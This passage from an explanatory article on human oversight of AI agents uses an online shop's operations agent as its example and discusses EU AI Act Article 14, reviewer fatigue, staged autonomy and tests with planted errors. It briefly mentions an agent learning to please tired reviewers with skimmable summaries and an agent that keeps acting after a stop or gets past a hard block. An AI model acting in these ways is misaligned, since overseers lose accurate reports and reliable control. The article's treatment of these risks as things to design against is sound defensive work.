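Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired reviewers who accept fluent summaries may teach it to write summaries that are easy to skim. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than a finding.

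Their remedies include breaks, regular practice without the agent, and rotation between tasks. The EDPS checklist likewise recommends testing operators without the automated system and rotating them. The shop could ask each engineer to diagnose a simulated database failure unaided every three months, then compare the result with the planted-error tests:

- If unaided performance falls, the engineer probably needs practice.
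- If it holds steady but the engineer catches fewer planted errors, inattention is more likely, and shorter sessions or fewer requests may help.

Small samples make a decline hard to confirm. A fall from 27 catches out of 30 to 21 out of 30 is only borderline evidence of a real change, so the shop should look for a trend over several quarters. Rotation also has a drawback, because experienced people are better at resisting wrong advice. The shop should therefore rotate the work only among engineers who know the payment system.

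### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

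These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

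The shop's agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, and restarting an online shop's servers resembles none of them. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might well be covered. Adding a reviewer would not make that agent exempt, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported by the law firm Arthur Cox, treat oversight as a duty for high-risk systems and not as a way to avoid the classification.

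Article 14 does not specify how much time a person must have to intervene. Data protection guidance addresses this more directly. The EDPS says that human judgement can help in unforeseen situations only if the operator has "sufficient time to react". Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* reports that the Spanish authority wants the reviewer to have enough time to deal with the decision realistically. None of this guidance gives a figure in seconds or minutes.

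Because no single figure would suit every decision, a regulator could require organisations to record the time available for each kind of decision, measure how long response and review take, and show that they fit within that time.

### When to change an agent's autonomy

Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action. Evidence from one class does not count towards another, and some actions always require approval. At the shop, correctly archiving 10,000 logs would therefore not justify letting the agent choose which volumes to delete.

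When an action is rare, its record can hardly justify giving the agent more freedom. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checked actions without a mistake. The agent restarts 48 servers a day, so it could reach 300 restarts in about a week. At eight deletions a day, 300 deletions would take 38 working days. If the shop rehearses the database switch once a month, 300 rehearsals would take 25 years. The case for an automatic switch therefore has to rest on its narrow, fixed procedure and on the conditions that software checks first.

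Narrowing an agent's authority should be much quicker than widening it. If an agent keeps acting after a stop or gets past a hard block even once, the shop should suspend the affected permission immediately, because those controls are supposed to work every time.

Changes to the system also make old results less reliable. Hsu and colleagues would withdraw an agent's assurance if a model change could alter its behaviour, if it gained more consequential actions, or if it lost a critical control. In their worked examples, the assurance lasts a month at most. The EDPS checklist also calls for a new review of human oversight whenever the system is updated. The shop should return an updated agent to tighter limits until the shop has repeated the relevant tests.

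If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the shop should pause deletions rather than drop the approval gate, and improve the screen or the review before trying again. The pause costs about $10 a day in storage. The shop should not add another approval step, because that would give tired reviewers more to read. Frequent interventions may mean the agent itself is at fault, and the EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent intervention to work properly.

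The person who decides whether to widen an agent's authority should not be the one who gains most from faster work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation for reviewers, and it matters at least as much when widening authority, since one decision may affect thousands of later actions.

### The shop's completed design

The grades combine the adapted regulators' category with how fast loss grows while the action waits. All the figures are invented.

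| Action | Grade | Time available | Form of oversight | Default on silence | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive logs | II, over weeks | Weeks | Preset limits and a sampled audit | Files outside the listed folders stay where they are | 20 an hour | Ask the agent to archive a file outside the folders, and retrieve one from the archive |
| Restart a web server | II, by the minute | Minutes | Preset limits, after software confirms the failure | Restart within the limits | One every four minutes, 8 an hour, 75 a day | Send a false failure report, and count restarts after a stop |
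| Delete an old storage volume | IV, almost no loss | Weeks or longer | Approval gate with a daily list and 20 minutes for each volume | Keep the volume and ask again | Approved identifiers only, one every ten minutes, ten a day, data kept for 30 days | Plant 30 wrong volumes over 15 weeks, and restore a deleted test volume |
| Switch the payment database | III, by the minute | 15 minutes, or up to an hour in the holding state | Calls to three people, with a ten-minute window before an automatic switch | Run the rehearsed switch if its conditions are met, and otherwise hold | One automatic switch in 24 hours | Run eight unannounced night drills on a copy, some with a second fault |
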